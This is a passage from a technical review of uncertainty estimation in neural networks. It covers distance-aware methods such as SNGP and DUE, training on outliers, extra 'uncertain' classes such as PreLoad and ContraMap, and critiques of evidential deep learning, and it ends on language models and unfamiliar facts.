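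Liu and colleagues used the same data to test the two components separately. A restricted network with an ordinary output layer was overconfident away from the data, and so was an unrestricted network with a Gaussian-process output. Only the network with both components had low confidence there.

The usual training objective for deep kernel learning encourages feature collapse because it includes the penalty log |K + σ²I|, where K contains the covariances between the training inputs and σ² is the noise variance. For two training inputs with a prior variance of 1, a noise variance of 0.01 and a covariance of ρ, the determinant is 1.01² − ρ². The penalty is therefore 0.02 if their features are far apart (ρ = 0) and −3.2 if they almost coincide (ρ = 0.99), so the network can lower it by moving features together. The objective has no term for inputs outside the training set, so nothing prevents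 the network from moving their features to the same place.

van Amersfoort and colleagues measured the effect with two existing versions of deep kernel learning. They trained each on CIFAR-10 and used its uncertainty to separate CIFAR-10 test images from photographs of house numbers. An AUC of 0.5 means that the uncertainty is no better than guessing.

| Method | AUC, unrestricted network | AUC, restricted network | Accuracy, unrestricted | Accuracy, restricted |
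|---|---|---|---|---|
| SV-DKL | 0.498 | 0.959 | 93.6% | 95.7% |
| GPDNN | 0.876 | 0.958 | 93.7% | 95.6% |

High accuracy on familiar images evidently does not prevent collapse. The gap in the table is larger than the effect of the restriction alone, though, because the unrestricted models also used an older type of network. A network of the newer type with neither the restriction nor a Gaussian process had an AUC of 0.932.

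### How SNGP works

Liu and colleagues' method is the spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process, or SNGP. It requires the network to satisfy a two-sided bound for every pair of inputs:

L₁ · d(x, x′) ≤ ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖ ≤ L₂ · d(x, x′)

The lower limit prevents feature collapse, and the upper limit keeps a meaningless change to the input, such as slight noise, from moving the features far.

SNGP obtains the bound from residual blocks, which many modern networks already contain. A residual block outputs x + g(x), its own input plus a learned correction. Suppose that the corrections for two inputs never differ by more than α times the distance between the inputs, with α below 1. The corrections can then cancel at most a fraction α of the original distance, or add at most that much. After B blocks, the limits are

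L₁ = (1 − α)ᴮ and L₂ = (1 + α)ᴮ

With 12 blocks and α = 0.1, the network can shrink a distance to 28% of its original size or stretch it to 3.1 times that size. With α = 0.5, the limits are 0.02% and 130 times. Two inputs 10 apart could then have features only 0.002 apart, which a Gaussian process with a length scale of 1 would treat as the same input.

To control α, the software limits the spectral norm of each weight matrix, which is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. At every training step, the software estimates this norm, λ, and multiplies the matrix by c/λ if λ exceeds a chosen limit c. For example, if a matrix has a norm of 4 and the limit is 2, the software halves all its weights.

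A strict limit makes every block nearly copy its input, which leaves the network too simple to classify well. Liu and colleagues therefore tune the limit, c, on validation data. For DUE, van Amersfoort and colleagues chose the lowest value that did not significantly reduce accuracy, which was 3. The theorem gives no lower bound on distances at that value. It also requires the features to have as many dimensions as the input, but the DUE network reduces an image of 3,072 numbers to 640 features, so it must lose some information. The case for spectral normalisation in image networks therefore depends more on experiments than on the theorem.

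SNGP's output layer is a Gaussian process with a squared-exponential kernel and prior variance s², approximated by random Fourier features φ(x). SNGP computes φ(x) from the network's features h(x) instead of directly from the input x. Each class score is a weighted sum φ(x)ᵀβ, and ordinary training adjusts the weights β together with the rest of the network.

During the last pass through the training data, the software also computes how uncertain the output weights are. With two classes and a prior variance of 1 for each weight, the covariance matrix Σ comes from a Laplace approximation:

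Σ⁻¹ = I + Σᵢ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) φ(xᵢ)φ(xᵢ)ᵀ

The sum runs over the training inputs, and pᵢ is the predicted probability for input i. Inputs that the model classifies confidently add little to it. If φ has length 1, a hundred identical training inputs with p = 0.5 reduce the variance at that input from 1 to 0.04, but a hundred with p = 0.99 reduce it only to 0.50.

For a new input, SNGP adjusts the class probabilities in the same way as the last-layer Laplace approximation. It divides every score by √(1 + πv/8), where v is the variance of the scores at that input, and then applies the softmax function. Suppose three classes have scores of 4, 1 and 0. The leading class has a probability of 0.94 if the variance is 0, 0.90 if it is 1 and 0.70 if it is 10. With an exact kernel, the scores also approach zero far from the data, so the probabilities become equal. This takes one pass through the network,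 whereas an ensemble needs one pass per member.

The prior variance s² determines how strongly distance lowers confidence. Liu and colleagues chose it by minimising the logarithmic penalty on a small held-out set of familiar data. They found it had little effect on detecting unfamiliar inputs, since multiplying every variance by a constant leaves their order unchanged. But s² does change the predicted probabilities for those inputs, and these cannot be checked on held-out data that contains only familiar inputs.

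### DUE and the objection to random features

van Amersfoort and colleagues object that SNGP's random features are prone to variance starvation. In a one-dimensional test with a gap in the middle, SNGP's uncertainty in the gap was wide after 1,000 observations. After a million observations, it was as narrow there as at the data.

Liu and colleagues reply with a similar one-dimensional example in which random features closely matched an exact Gaussian process, apart from some wave-like artefacts. An inducing-point model fitted to the same data did not return to its prior away from the observations. Liu and colleagues say they meant the example only to show that random features can give valid uncertainty. The example does not answer the objection, which concerns cases with far more observations than features.

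DUE (deterministic uncertainty estimation) keeps the restricted network but replaces the random features with inducing points in the network's feature space. Ten inducing points were enough for CIFAR-10, which has ten classes. Before training, DUE groups a sample of training features into ten clusters and puts an inducing point at the centre of each. It sets the initial length scale to the average distance between the sampled features. DUE also applies spectral normalisation to the batch normalisation layers, which rescale the network's internal values. SNGP does not, although these layers can stretch distances by a factor of up to about 12 in trained networks.

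The next table gives the results for separating CIFAR-10 from house numbers. DUQ, an earlier method by some of the same researchers, measures the distance to a centre for each class.

| Method | Relative training time | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 1 | 96.2% | 0.932 |
| DUQ | 3.5 | 94.9% | 0.940 |
| SNGP | 1 | 96.0% | 0.940 |
| DUE | 1 | 95.6% | 0.958 |
| Ensemble of five networks | 5 | 96.6% | 0.967 |

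SNGP's advantage over the ordinary network is about as large as the standard errors, which were 0.006 and 0.008. DUE's advantage is clearer, but its accuracy was 0.6 percentage points lower. The ensemble was better on both measures, so the distance-aware methods are attractive here mainly because they need a fifth of the ensemble's computation.

van Amersfoort and colleagues also tested DUE on about 750 records from a health programme for infants. The model predicted how much each child would benefit from treatment and referred the most uncertain cases to an expert. Referring 10% of the cases at random left an average error of 0.91, and referring the most uncertain 10% left 0.48. For an ensemble of five networks, the errors were 1.14 and 0.76. In a harder version, the test children differed more from the training children and the models referred half of the cases. Choosing by uncertainty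 then cut the error by 36% for DUE and 32% for the ensemble, so most of DUE's lead in that version came from better predictions and not from better uncertainty.

### Performance under gradual shift

Going from animals and vehicles to house numbers is a sudden change. Deployed systems more often face gradual changes, such as fading light or a dirty lens, and their users need to know which predictions to stop trusting. *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (Postels, Segu and colleagues, 2022) tested gradual changes with 15 types of artificial corruption, each at five levels of severity, and with a driving simulator in which the sun gradually set and the rain grew heavier.

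Postels and colleagues conclude that most single-network methods are poorly calibrated under such shifts, but they use "calibrated" in an unusual sense. Most of the methods output a score rather than a probability, so the researchers measured how well the score separates wrong predictions from correct ones. A method can separate them perfectly even if its probabilities are far from the observed frequencies. The table gives the AUC for this separation. The last two columns show results for networks that labelled every pixel of a street scene.

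| Method | CIFAR-10, corrupted | CIFAR-100, corrupted | Street photographs, corrupted | Driving simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.782 | 0.762 | 0.815 | 0.854 |
| Dropout | 0.866 | 0.818 | 0.846 | 0.843 |
| Ensemble | 0.850 | 0.824 | 0.835 | 0.863 |
| SNGP | 0.833 | 0.788 | 0.833 | 0.853 |
| MIR | 0.790 | 0.726 | 0.729 | 0.744 |
| DDU | 0.673 | 0.635 | 0.731 | 0.467 |

DDU combines spectral normalisation with a score for how common an input's features were during training. MIR uses a similar score, but prevents collapse by training the network to reconstruct inputs from their features. Both detect unfamiliar data sets well, but DDU was slightly worse than guessing in the simulator. Postels and colleagues think this is because such scores do not depend on the network's prediction. A blurred truck, for example, can have common features and still lie on the boundary between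 "truck" and "car".

SNGP computes its uncertainty from the class probabilities, so the uncertainty reflects closeness to a decision boundary as well as distance from the data. In the simulator results that Postels and colleagues report, SNGP and the ordinary network scored almost the same, at 0.853 against 0.854, although they write that SNGP consistently beat the ordinary network. They left out DUE because they expected it to add little to the results for SNGP.

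Liu and colleagues regard ensembles and distance awareness as complementary, and recommend ensembles of SNGP models when there is enough compute. An ensemble mainly adds uncertainty near class boundaries, while SNGP adds it far from the data. Combining them is a reasonable response to the results on gradual shift, but it loses the computational savings of using a single model.

Postels and colleagues also trained networks on handwritten digits with different strengths of restriction and tested them on digits rotated by up to 180 degrees. For the distance-aware methods, a stronger restriction did not reliably give better uncertainty estimates. They suspect that the methods preserve the wrong distance. Spectral normalisation preserves the straight-line distance between images' pixel values, but two images can be far apart by that measure and still show the same thing.

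### A variance score for a trained robot policy

SNGP and DUE change how a network is trained. Keller, Bloße and colleagues (2026), in *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies*, instead add a Gaussian-process variance to a network that is already trained. A vision-language-action policy receives camera images, a written instruction and readings of the robot's position, and outputs arm movements. A robot that recognises an unfamiliar situation can ask for help or another demonstration before it starts.

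The score uses between 1,437 and 1,512 support inputs, which are the starting observations of the demonstrations used to train the policy. The software runs the policy on each one and stores the resulting features, rescaled so that no direction dominates. The score for a new observation is the posterior variance of a Gaussian process at that observation's features. The process has a squared-exponential kernel, a prior variance of 1 and a small constant λ in place of the noise variance. With λ = 0.001, the score is about 0.001 at an isolated support input and close to 1 far from all of them. Because the variance does not depend on observed outputs, computing the score does not require knowing which movements were correct or whether the robot succeeded.

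Keller and colleagues tested two versions of the score on SmolVLA, a small policy of this type. The backbone score uses features from the part of the network that combines the images with the instruction, and the action score uses features from the part that generates movements. They used the ten simulated household tasks of the LIBERO-10 benchmark, three of which the policy had trained on. They mainly compared the two scores with a published ensemble score that measures the disagreement between two separately trained policies.

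| Measure | Backbone score | Action score | Two-policy ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with failure across tasks | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Success after 75 requests for demonstrations | 65.7% | 61.8% | 61.9% |
| Extra computing per round of five requests | 1 minute | 12 minutes | 44 minutes |
| AUC for detecting altered starting observations | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.80 |

Requesting demonstrations at random led to a success rate of 54.7%. With only three training runs per method, the scores in the first two rows are too close to rank the methods, but the saving in computation is clear.

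Keller and colleagues point out that some of these figures prove little. Counting each task's demonstrations alone gave a rank correlation of 0.82, so the first row mostly shows that the scores reflect which tasks the training covered. The procedure also allowed requests for demonstrations that the policy already had. The variance drops as soon as a demonstration is added to the support, so all 75 requests guided by the new scores returned new demonstrations, compared with an average of 69 for the ensemble and 46 for random requests. Part of the gain over random requests may therefore come from avoiding repeats.

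Ranking situations within one task was much harder. Keller and colleagues used each score to choose which situations to hand to a stronger policy. They rated the choices on a scale where 0 is random choice and 1 is the best choice in hindsight. After ten rounds of random requests, the action score did best, at 0.11. The starting situations of a task differ little, and much of the variation in success came from chance during the movement. When the researchers deliberately altered the inputs, the action score reached 0.46 and the other two reached 0.40. The stronger policy had trained on the same kinds of alteration, which gave it an unusual advantage in these situations.

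The altered inputs also show where a feature-based distance can fail. Both new scores detected an instruction in German every time, and they usually detected an instruction that belonged to another task and named objects absent from the scene, even though the training data contained the instruction and the scene separately. But when the robot's reported hand position was wrong by 3 cm, the backbone score did no better than chance (AUC 0.50), while a separate score on the position readings alone had an AUC of 1.00. The backbone score compresses 2,888 numbers, of which only eight are position readings, so the compression may have hidden the error. Keller and colleagues did not constrain the policy to preserve distances, because that would have required retraining it.

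Unfamiliar inputs do not always impair performance. Mild image noise raised the scores computed from the wrist camera, but the robot succeeded as often as before. Blacking out the wrist camera, which was also detectable from the scores, reduced the robot's success rate to zero.

### Distant inputs with known answers

An extreme example of a known class can lie far from the training data and still have an obvious label. Suppose a classifier separates cherries from melons by diameter, after training on cherries of 2 to 3 cm and melons of 12 to 20 cm. A Gaussian-process classifier with a prior mean of zero and a length scale of 4 cm gives a 40 cm fruit a probability of about 0.5 of being a melon. An ordinary classifier, whose confidence grows with distance from the boundary, gives a probability close to 1. The higher probability is justified by the knowledge that even very large fruit are melons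 rather than cherries, but the training data support this only up to 20 cm.

Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, constructed a case in which distance from the training data is misleading on average. The target is sin(x² + y²), which depends only on the distance r from the origin and repeats whenever r² increases by 2π. The 1,200 training points have r between 1 and 2.2, and the test queries have r between 2.2 and 4.

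Anyone who knows the period can answer many of these queries from the training data. At r = 3, for example, r² is 9. Subtracting 2π gives 2.72, which is inside the training range of 1 to 4.84, so the answer is the value already observed at r = 1.65. At r = 2.5, r² is 6.25, and adding or subtracting multiples of 2π never gives a value in the training range. The answerable queries have r between about 2.70 and 3.34 or between 3.68 and 4, and make up 56.3% of the total.

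These answerable queries were farther from the training data than the unanswerable ones, with a mean distance to the nearest training point of 1.16 against 0.82. In a random pair of one answerable and one unanswerable query, the answerable one was farther away 69% of the time. A detector that abstains on the most distant queries would therefore tend to reject the answerable ones first. An ensemble of six networks did no better, because its members disagreed more on the answerable queries. Its average error was 4.43 on the answerable queries and 4.21 on the unanswerable ones, although the true values all lie between −1 and 1.

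The definition of distance awareness requires a suitable distance, and straight-line distance does not suit a periodic quantity. A Gaussian process with a periodic kernel applied to r² would assign low uncertainty to the answerable queries and high uncertainty to many of the others. But choosing that kernel requires the engineer to know the law in advance, and the training data cover only 61% of one period.

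Rocha and colleagues instead search for the law itself. Their program tried formulas built from a fixed list of operations and recovered sin(x² + y²) exactly. This formula also gives values for the queries they class as unanswerable, so those queries are unanswerable only to someone who knows the curve's period but not its shape. When they removed sine from the list, the program returned a wrong formula without warning. The only sign of trouble was the formula's error on the training data, which was 0.02 instead of practically zero.

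## Networks trained to output their own ignorance

A network can also learn from examples when to be uncertain. Engineers train it on additional inputs that belong to none of the classes, and penalise confident predictions on them. This requires no special layers or measure of distance, but someone has to choose the unfamiliar inputs.

### Training on noise images

Hein and colleagues, who proved that ReLU networks become almost certain far from their data, also proposed two training methods to reduce this confidence. The simpler one, confidence-enhancing data augmentation (CEDA), minimises

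(1/N) Σᵢ −log p(yᵢ | xᵢ) + λ E[log maxₖ p(k | z)]

The first term is the usual penalty on the N training images. The second is a weight λ times the average logarithm of the network's confidence on noise images z. With ten classes, this logarithm is −0.11 at a confidence of 0.9 and reaches its minimum of −2.30 when the prediction is uniform. To make the noise, the software either shuffles the pixels of a training image or draws every pixel at random. It then blurs the result and restores the contrast.

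Low confidence on a noise image does not guarantee low confidence on similar images. Adversarial confidence-enhancing training (ACET) therefore searches near each noise image for the image on which the network is most confident, and penalises the confidence there. The search takes 40 steps and may change each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. The table shows average confidence for networks trained on CIFAR-10, where a uniform prediction has a confidence of 0.10.

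| Test images | Ordinary training | CEDA | ACET |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.949 | 0.946 | 0.948 |
| Noise | 0.825 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Worst case near each noise image | 1.000 | 0.985 | 0.112 |
| House numbers | 0.800 | 0.327 | 0.263 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.764 | 0.761 | 0.764 |
| Classrooms | 0.738 | 0.735 | 0.745 |

Neither method made the network less accurate on familiar images. Both greatly lowered its confidence on house numbers but barely changed it on CIFAR-100 or classrooms, whose photographs are structured more like the training images. Noise worked better for a network trained on house numbers. ACET reduced that network's average confidence on classrooms from 0.72 to 0.15.

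The training objective helps to explain why noise can fail. Suppose that the training images near some input all have the same label and have density a, and that the noise has density b there after multiplication by λ. If the network gives this label its highest probability, p, the input contributes

−a log p + b log p = (b − a) log p

The best value of p is 1 if a is larger than b, and the best prediction is uniform if b is larger. Near a photograph of a classroom, both densities are practically zero, so the objective barely constrains the prediction. The network's confidence there depends on how it generalises from other images.

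The ReLU theorem also applies to networks trained with ACET. In Hein and colleagues' test with scaled noise images, ACET raised the median scaling factor needed for 99.9% confidence from 8.1 to 45.3 for CIFAR-10 but left it at 9.9 for CIFAR-100. When pixel values were moved back into the valid range, the CIFAR-10 network had confidence above 95% on only 3.4% of the scaled images, down from 99.9%. For the network trained on house numbers, the share was still 50.2%.

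### Training on real outliers

Outlier exposure, which Dan Hendrycks and colleagues proposed at about the same time, trains the network to output a uniform distribution on a large collection of real images instead of on noise.

If the penalty is the cross-entropy between the uniform distribution and the prediction, the best prediction changes gradually instead of switching at a threshold. With densities a and b as before, it mixes the training label, with weight a/(a + b), and the uniform distribution, with weight b/(a + b). If the outliers are four times as dense as the training images at some input, and there are ten classes, the label gets a probability of 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.28.

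This has the same form as the mixture that Liu and colleagues derived from their worst-case argument, where the weight was the probability that an input lies inside the training support. Outlier exposure supplies that weight, but its value depends on which outliers the engineer collects and how heavily the objective counts them. In the example, doubling λ lowers the label's probability to 0.20 for the same input.

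Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024), in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*, compared several methods that train on outliers, using 300,000 random images as the outliers. With the detector set to accept 95% of familiar images, outlier exposure reduced the share of unfamiliar images accepted from 51.1% to 11.7% for networks trained on CIFAR-10, and from 77.2% to 60.2% for CIFAR-100.

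These figures are averages over six test sets. For the CIFAR networks, four contain pictures and two contain artificial noise, so the averages are weak evidence about other kinds of input, such as X-rays. Unless the engineer filters the random photographs, some will contain cats and trucks, and training on those as outliers teaches the classifier to be uncertain about its own classes.

### An extra class for everything else

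An engineer can also give the network an extra output, meaning "none of these", and label all the outliers with it instead of training for a uniform prediction. A classifier of cats, dogs and trucks can then assign most of its probability for a teapot to the extra class. With the densities above, the best probability for this class is b/(a + b), the weight that outlier exposure gives to the uniform distribution. Because the network outputs this weight separately, users can distinguish it from doubt between cats and dogs.

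A plain extra class does not prevent high confidence far from the data. The ReLU theorem still applies, so if the score for "truck" rises faster than the score for the extra class in some direction, the probability of "truck" approaches 1.

Rashid and colleagues solve this with a method called PreLoad, which computes the extra score from the squares of the network's final features G₁(x), …, G_d(x):

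extra score = w₁G₁(x)² + … + w_dG_d(x)² + b

Training must keep all the weights w₁, …, w_d positive. The scores of the ordinary classes are weighted sums of the features, so if the features grow in proportion to distance, these scores grow at most linearly with distance. The extra score grows with the square of the distance and eventually exceeds them.

One theorem shows that, for any network with this extra class, the probability of an ordinary class cannot approach 1 as an input moves outwards along a ray. This guarantee is weak on its own, since the probability could still approach 0.9999. A second theorem shows that, for ReLU networks that meet a mild condition on their slopes, the probability of the extra class approaches 1 in almost every direction.

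The theorem does not specify how far away this happens. Suppose the only feature is x, the two ordinary classes have scores of 2x and 0, and the extra class has a score of 0.05x² − 3. The first class has a probability of 0.88 at x = 1 and more than 0.9999 at x = 10. The extra class overtakes it only at about x = 41. If the training data end at x = 2, the network gives the first class a probability close to 1 over most of the range from 2 to 41, where it has no data. The theorem covers only the limit, so the outliers used in training have to correct this overconfidence.

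The next table gives the share of unfamiliar inputs that each detector wrongly accepted after training on CIFAR-10. Rashid and colleagues made the distant inputs by either multiplying random images by 10,000 or moving them 10,000 units in a random direction. DDU, which scores how common an input's features were during training, does not use outliers.

| Method | Unfamiliar images | Multiplied by 10,000 | Moved in a random direction |
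|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 51.1% | 100.0% | 99.7% |
| DDU | 38.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Outlier exposure | 11.7% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Plain extra class | 5.7% | 20.0% | 40.0% |
| PreLoad | 6.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

PreLoad rejected all the distant inputs, as the theorem suggests. On unfamiliar images it was no better than the plain extra class, so its improvement over outlier exposure on those images comes from the extra class and not from squaring the features. The plain extra class was unreliable on distant inputs. Its error rate there averaged 20.0% over five training runs, with a standard error of 20.0 points, which is what one complete failure and four perfect runs would produce.

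The squared score is unnecessary for some networks. Rashid and colleagues point out that layer normalisation, which rescales a layer's values separately for each input, keeps the scores computed after it within fixed limits. The confidence of such a network therefore cannot approach 1 as inputs move further from the training data, although it can still be very high.

An extra class can cause problems when familiar inputs are degraded, because a blurred photograph of a truck may resemble the outliers. As the corruption of CIFAR-10 images became more severe, calibration error grew more for the plain extra class than for any other method except the ordinary network. Outlier exposure had the lowest calibration error on these images, followed by a version of PreLoad that starts from an already trained network. That version did best on handwritten digits rotated by more than 30 degrees.

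### ContraMap

An extra class suits robot maps because the possible inputs are the locations on the map, and the engineer can scatter artificial points over all of them. *ContraMap* (Le and Zhi, 2026) adds an "uncertain" class to a Hilbert map, a type of map that takes little compute to train but stores no variance.

The features are kernel bumps centred on several thousand reference points spread evenly over the map. A single softmax turns weighted sums of these features into probabilities for "free", "occupied" and "uncertain". The training points for the first two classes come from the laser data. For the third, the software draws an equal number of artificial points uniformly over the whole map. Observed points outnumber artificial ones in a well-scanned corridor, while an unseen room contains only artificial points.

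The probability of the extra class follows from Bayes' rule. Let α be the share of training points that come from observations, and let p_data and p_noise be the densities of the observed and artificial points. The probability that a training point at x is artificial is

p(uncertain | x) = (1 − α) p_noise(x) / (α p_data(x) + (1 − α) p_noise(x))

A softmax with enough features and training approximates this probability. If the artificial points are uniformly distributed and the density of observed points falls with distance from the data, the score rises with that distance.

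The score also depends on how many artificial points the engineer adds. When mapping tabletop scenes, Le and Zhi found that too much noise made the reconstruction worse, so they added only 2.5% as many artificial points as observed ones. The table shows the formula's output for both amounts.

| Density of observed points divided by density of artificial points | Score with as much noise as data | Score with noise at 2.5% of the data |
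|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.002 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.024 |
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.20 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.71 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Where the two densities are equal, the score is 0.50 in one setting and 0.024 in the other. The locations rank in the same order in both columns, but a planner that avoids every place with a score above 0.5 would rule out much more space in the first setting. Le and Zhi say that the score preserves the order of uncertainty but is not strictly calibrated. The argument about order also depends on the noise being uniform, but in the tabletop scenes the software concentrated the artificial points near objects.

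Because the formula uses relative densities, the score does not fall as evidence accumulates evenly. If a robot scans every place ten times as often and the software adds ten times as much noise, all the scores stay the same. The score can even rise in a place where the robot has lost no information. Suppose two rooms of equal size each have 1,000 observed points, spread evenly, so both score 0.50. The robot then collects 8,000 more points in the first room, and the software again adds as much noise as data. The score falls to 0.36 in the first room but rises to 0.83 in the second.

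The method's main advantage is speed. A Bayesian Hilbert map has to invert a matrix with one row per feature, and the Intel office map has 5,600 features. The comparison below gives the AUC for separating occupied from free points on that map.

| Map | AUC | Training time | Time to predict the whole map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hilbert map | 0.964 | 2.0 s | 0.20 s |
| Bayesian Hilbert map | 0.969 | 288 s | 65 s |
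| ContraMap | 0.963 | 2.5 s | 0.22 s |

On the four other maps that Le and Zhi tested, ContraMap's AUC equalled or slightly exceeded that of the Bayesian map. In 100 tabletop scenes, ContraMap's reconstructions overlapped the true objects slightly less than those of V-PRISM, a Bayesian method (0.485 against 0.499), but each reconstruction took 3.8 seconds instead of 230.

These results show that the extra class does little harm to the map of observed space, but they are not a test of the "uncertain" score. The researchers trained on 90% of the observed points and tested on the other 10%, so every test point was somewhere the laser had reached. They judged the score in unobserved space only by eye, from pictures in which unseen areas and the space behind objects appear uncertain.

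### Evidence counts and the Dirichlet distribution

An extra class gives a single score for unfamiliarity. Evidential deep learning instead trains a network to output a distribution over all the class probabilities it considers possible. Chen, Gao and Xu (2024), in *Revisiting Essential and Nonessential Settings of Evidential Deep Learning*, describe the standard form. For K classes, the network outputs K non-negative numbers e₁, …, e_K, known as evidence. They determine the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution:

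αₖ = eₖ + 1

This distribution extends to K classes the Beta distribution that some robot maps use to count hits and misses. If S is the sum of the parameters, the predicted probability of class k is αₖ/S. The uncertainty mass, which other researchers call vacuity, is

u = K / S

Vacuity is 1 when there is no evidence and falls towards 0 as the total evidence grows, whichever classes the evidence favours. The following examples have three classes.

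| Evidence | Predicted probabilities | Vacuity |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 1.00 |
| 12, 0, 0 | 0.87, 0.07, 0.07 | 0.20 |
| 12, 12, 12 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.08 |

Vacuity separates a lack of evidence from conflicting evidence, as the mass on "unknown" does in an evidential grid. But the network's evidence is the output of a fitted function, whereas a map's counts come from actual readings. No training example is labeled with a correct amount of evidence, so the training objective has to produce suitable amounts indirectly.

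The original objective is the expected squared error between the true label and class probabilities drawn from the Dirichlet distribution. This equals the squared error of the mean prediction plus the variance of the distribution. For three classes, evidence of 12 for the correct class gives an expected error of 0.042, and evidence of 120 gives 0.0007. Training therefore pushes the evidence ever higher, even if the network has seen very little data. To counteract this, most versions add a regulariser, a penalty for moving away from the flat Dirichlet distribution in which every parameter is 1. In the standard form, this penalty applies only to the evidence for incorrect classes.

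Chen and colleagues argue that neither the variance term nor the regulariser is necessary. The variance term can make overconfidence worse, and the regulariser removes information that the amount of evidence would otherwise carry. Their simplified method fits only the mean prediction to the label and replaces K in the formula for vacuity with an adjustable constant.

### Uncertainty that data do not reduce

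Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, show that the epistemic uncertainty of evidential networks generally does not shrink as data accumulate. They prove that several objectives that other researchers had justified in different ways are equivalent. For a regulariser with weight λ, all of them train the network towards

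αₖ = 1 + ηₖ/λ

where ηₖ is the true probability of class k for that input. The true probabilities sum to 1, so S = K + 1/λ. The number of training examples does not appear in the formula. The original squared-error objective also has a fixed target, although no simple formula describes it.

The reason is that the objective averages the penalty over the training examples, whereas Bayes' rule adds up the information from each one. If an engineer starts from a flat Dirichlet distribution and observes n labels for the same input, Bayes' rule gives αₖ = 1 + nₖ, where nₖ is the number of labels of class k, so the total is S = K + n. In an evidential network, 1/λ replaces n, so the regulariser's weight λ sets a fictitious number of observations. With ten classes, the vacuities are as follows.

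| Labels observed for the input | Bayes' rule | Evidential target, λ = 0.1 | Evidential target, λ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.09 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.09 |
| 100,000 | 0.0001 | 0.50 | 0.09 |

Shen and colleagues also tested this by training evidential networks on samples of increasing size. Accuracy on test data improved, but the average epistemic uncertainty hardly changed. The networks' estimates of aleatoric uncertainty depended on λ too, although the randomness of the labels was the same in every case.

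Suppose an engineer could collect many new training sets of the same size and train an ordinary network on each. The spread of the networks' predictions for an input would show how much the prediction depends on the particular training set. In *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024) argue that an evidential network should output something close to this spread, and they compare evidential networks with it.

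Without a regulariser, the training objective does not reward a network for outputting a Dirichlet distribution that reflects its ignorance. Some objectives depend only on the mean prediction. With two classes, the parameters (1, 1) and (100, 100) both give a mean of 0.5 and have the same penalty, although the first distribution is flat and the second is narrow. In 40 training runs on the same 1,000 examples, the fitted parameters varied widely. Other objectives average the penalty over draws from the Dirichlet distribution. The best solution for these can put all the probability on a single point, which leaves no epistemic uncertainty even when the training set is small.

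A regulariser removes these problems, but it also sets the total amount of uncertainty, which Jürgens and colleagues describe as an uncertainty budget for the training examples. The size of this budget depends on λ. They prove that the output differs from the reference for some value of λ and some input, but another value could still work. They therefore ran a simulation with one input variable, two classes and training data in only half of the input range. For the values of λ they tried, from 0 to 0.5, the output stayed relatively far from the reference both inside and outside the training support.

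The reference depends on the type of network and the training procedure, and Jürgens and colleagues do not present it as the true epistemic uncertainty. Networks trained on different samples may also extrapolate in the same wrong way, which would make the reference overconfident outside the support.

### Evidence as a detection score

Most users of evidential networks want to detect unfamiliar inputs, which depends only on the order of the scores. A vacuity of 0.09 on familiar images is harmless if unfamiliar images usually score higher. Both critiques accept this use. Shen and colleagues compare evidential networks to energy-based detectors, in which a similar total score is trained to be high on familiar inputs and low on outliers. They found that smaller values of λ improved detection in networks trained on CIFAR-10, although smaller values also lower the stated uncertainty on familiar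 images.

In *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model*, Ramirez Milian and Oosterhuis (2026) train a network to predict how likely people are to click on search results. The network outputs a Beta distribution for each result's relevance. They acknowledge that their objective can reach its optimum when the distribution puts all its probability on one point. They defend the method in a similar way, citing an argument by Nis Meinert and colleagues that evidential learning is a useful heuristic and gives a reasonable proxy for uncertainty, not an exact measure.

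Even when evidence is used only as a detection score, something must keep it low on unfamiliar inputs. The fixed target applies only where there are training data, so an objective without outliers does not constrain evidence elsewhere, and the network's design can make it rise there. If even one score of a ReLU network keeps rising along a ray, and the function that converts scores to evidence has no upper limit, the evidence grows without limit and vacuity approaches zero.

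Two modifications address this problem. Prior networks also train on outliers, with the flat Dirichlet distribution as the target. Posterior networks calculate the evidence from a density estimate, which measures how common an input's features were in each class during training. In experiments by Shen and colleagues, neither type clearly outperformed an evidential network without these modifications. The benefit of training on outliers depended strongly on the type of network, and the density estimates could perform badly even with a moderate number of features.

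Shen and colleagues had more success by training several ordinary networks on different random subsets of the data, then training one evidential network to reproduce the spread of their predictions. Training takes longer, but a prediction still needs only one pass through one network. The method was among the best at detecting unfamiliar images, especially for networks trained on CIFAR-100, and its epistemic uncertainty fell as the amount of data grew. But like any ensemble, it depends on the ordinary networks disagreeing about unfamiliar inputs.

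## Language models asked about what they did not learn

Training on outliers requires someone to choose inputs from outside the training support, but for a language model it is hard to tell which inputs those are. A language model is a network that takes in text and assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word). Developers first train it on a vast, usually unpublished collection of text (pretraining), then adjust it on a much smaller set of examples or rewards (fine-tuning).

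### Familiar questions about unfamiliar facts

Cen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Perturbation is All You Need for Extrapolating Language Models*, point out that a model in use almost never receives a prompt that exactly matches its training text. Strictly speaking, then, nearly every prompt is outside the training support. They therefore measure how far a prompt is from the nearest training text, for example by Hamming distance, the number of positions at which two sequences differ.

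By that measure, "When was Albert Einstein born?" is only two words away from "When was Adam Kalai born?", although far more texts give Einstein's birthday than that of Kalai, a computer scientist. "Please give Einstein's birth date" differs from the first question at every word position but asks for the same fact. A distance based on meaning would place the two Einstein questions close together. But it would still compare only the questions, so it could not show whether the training text contained Kalai's birthday.

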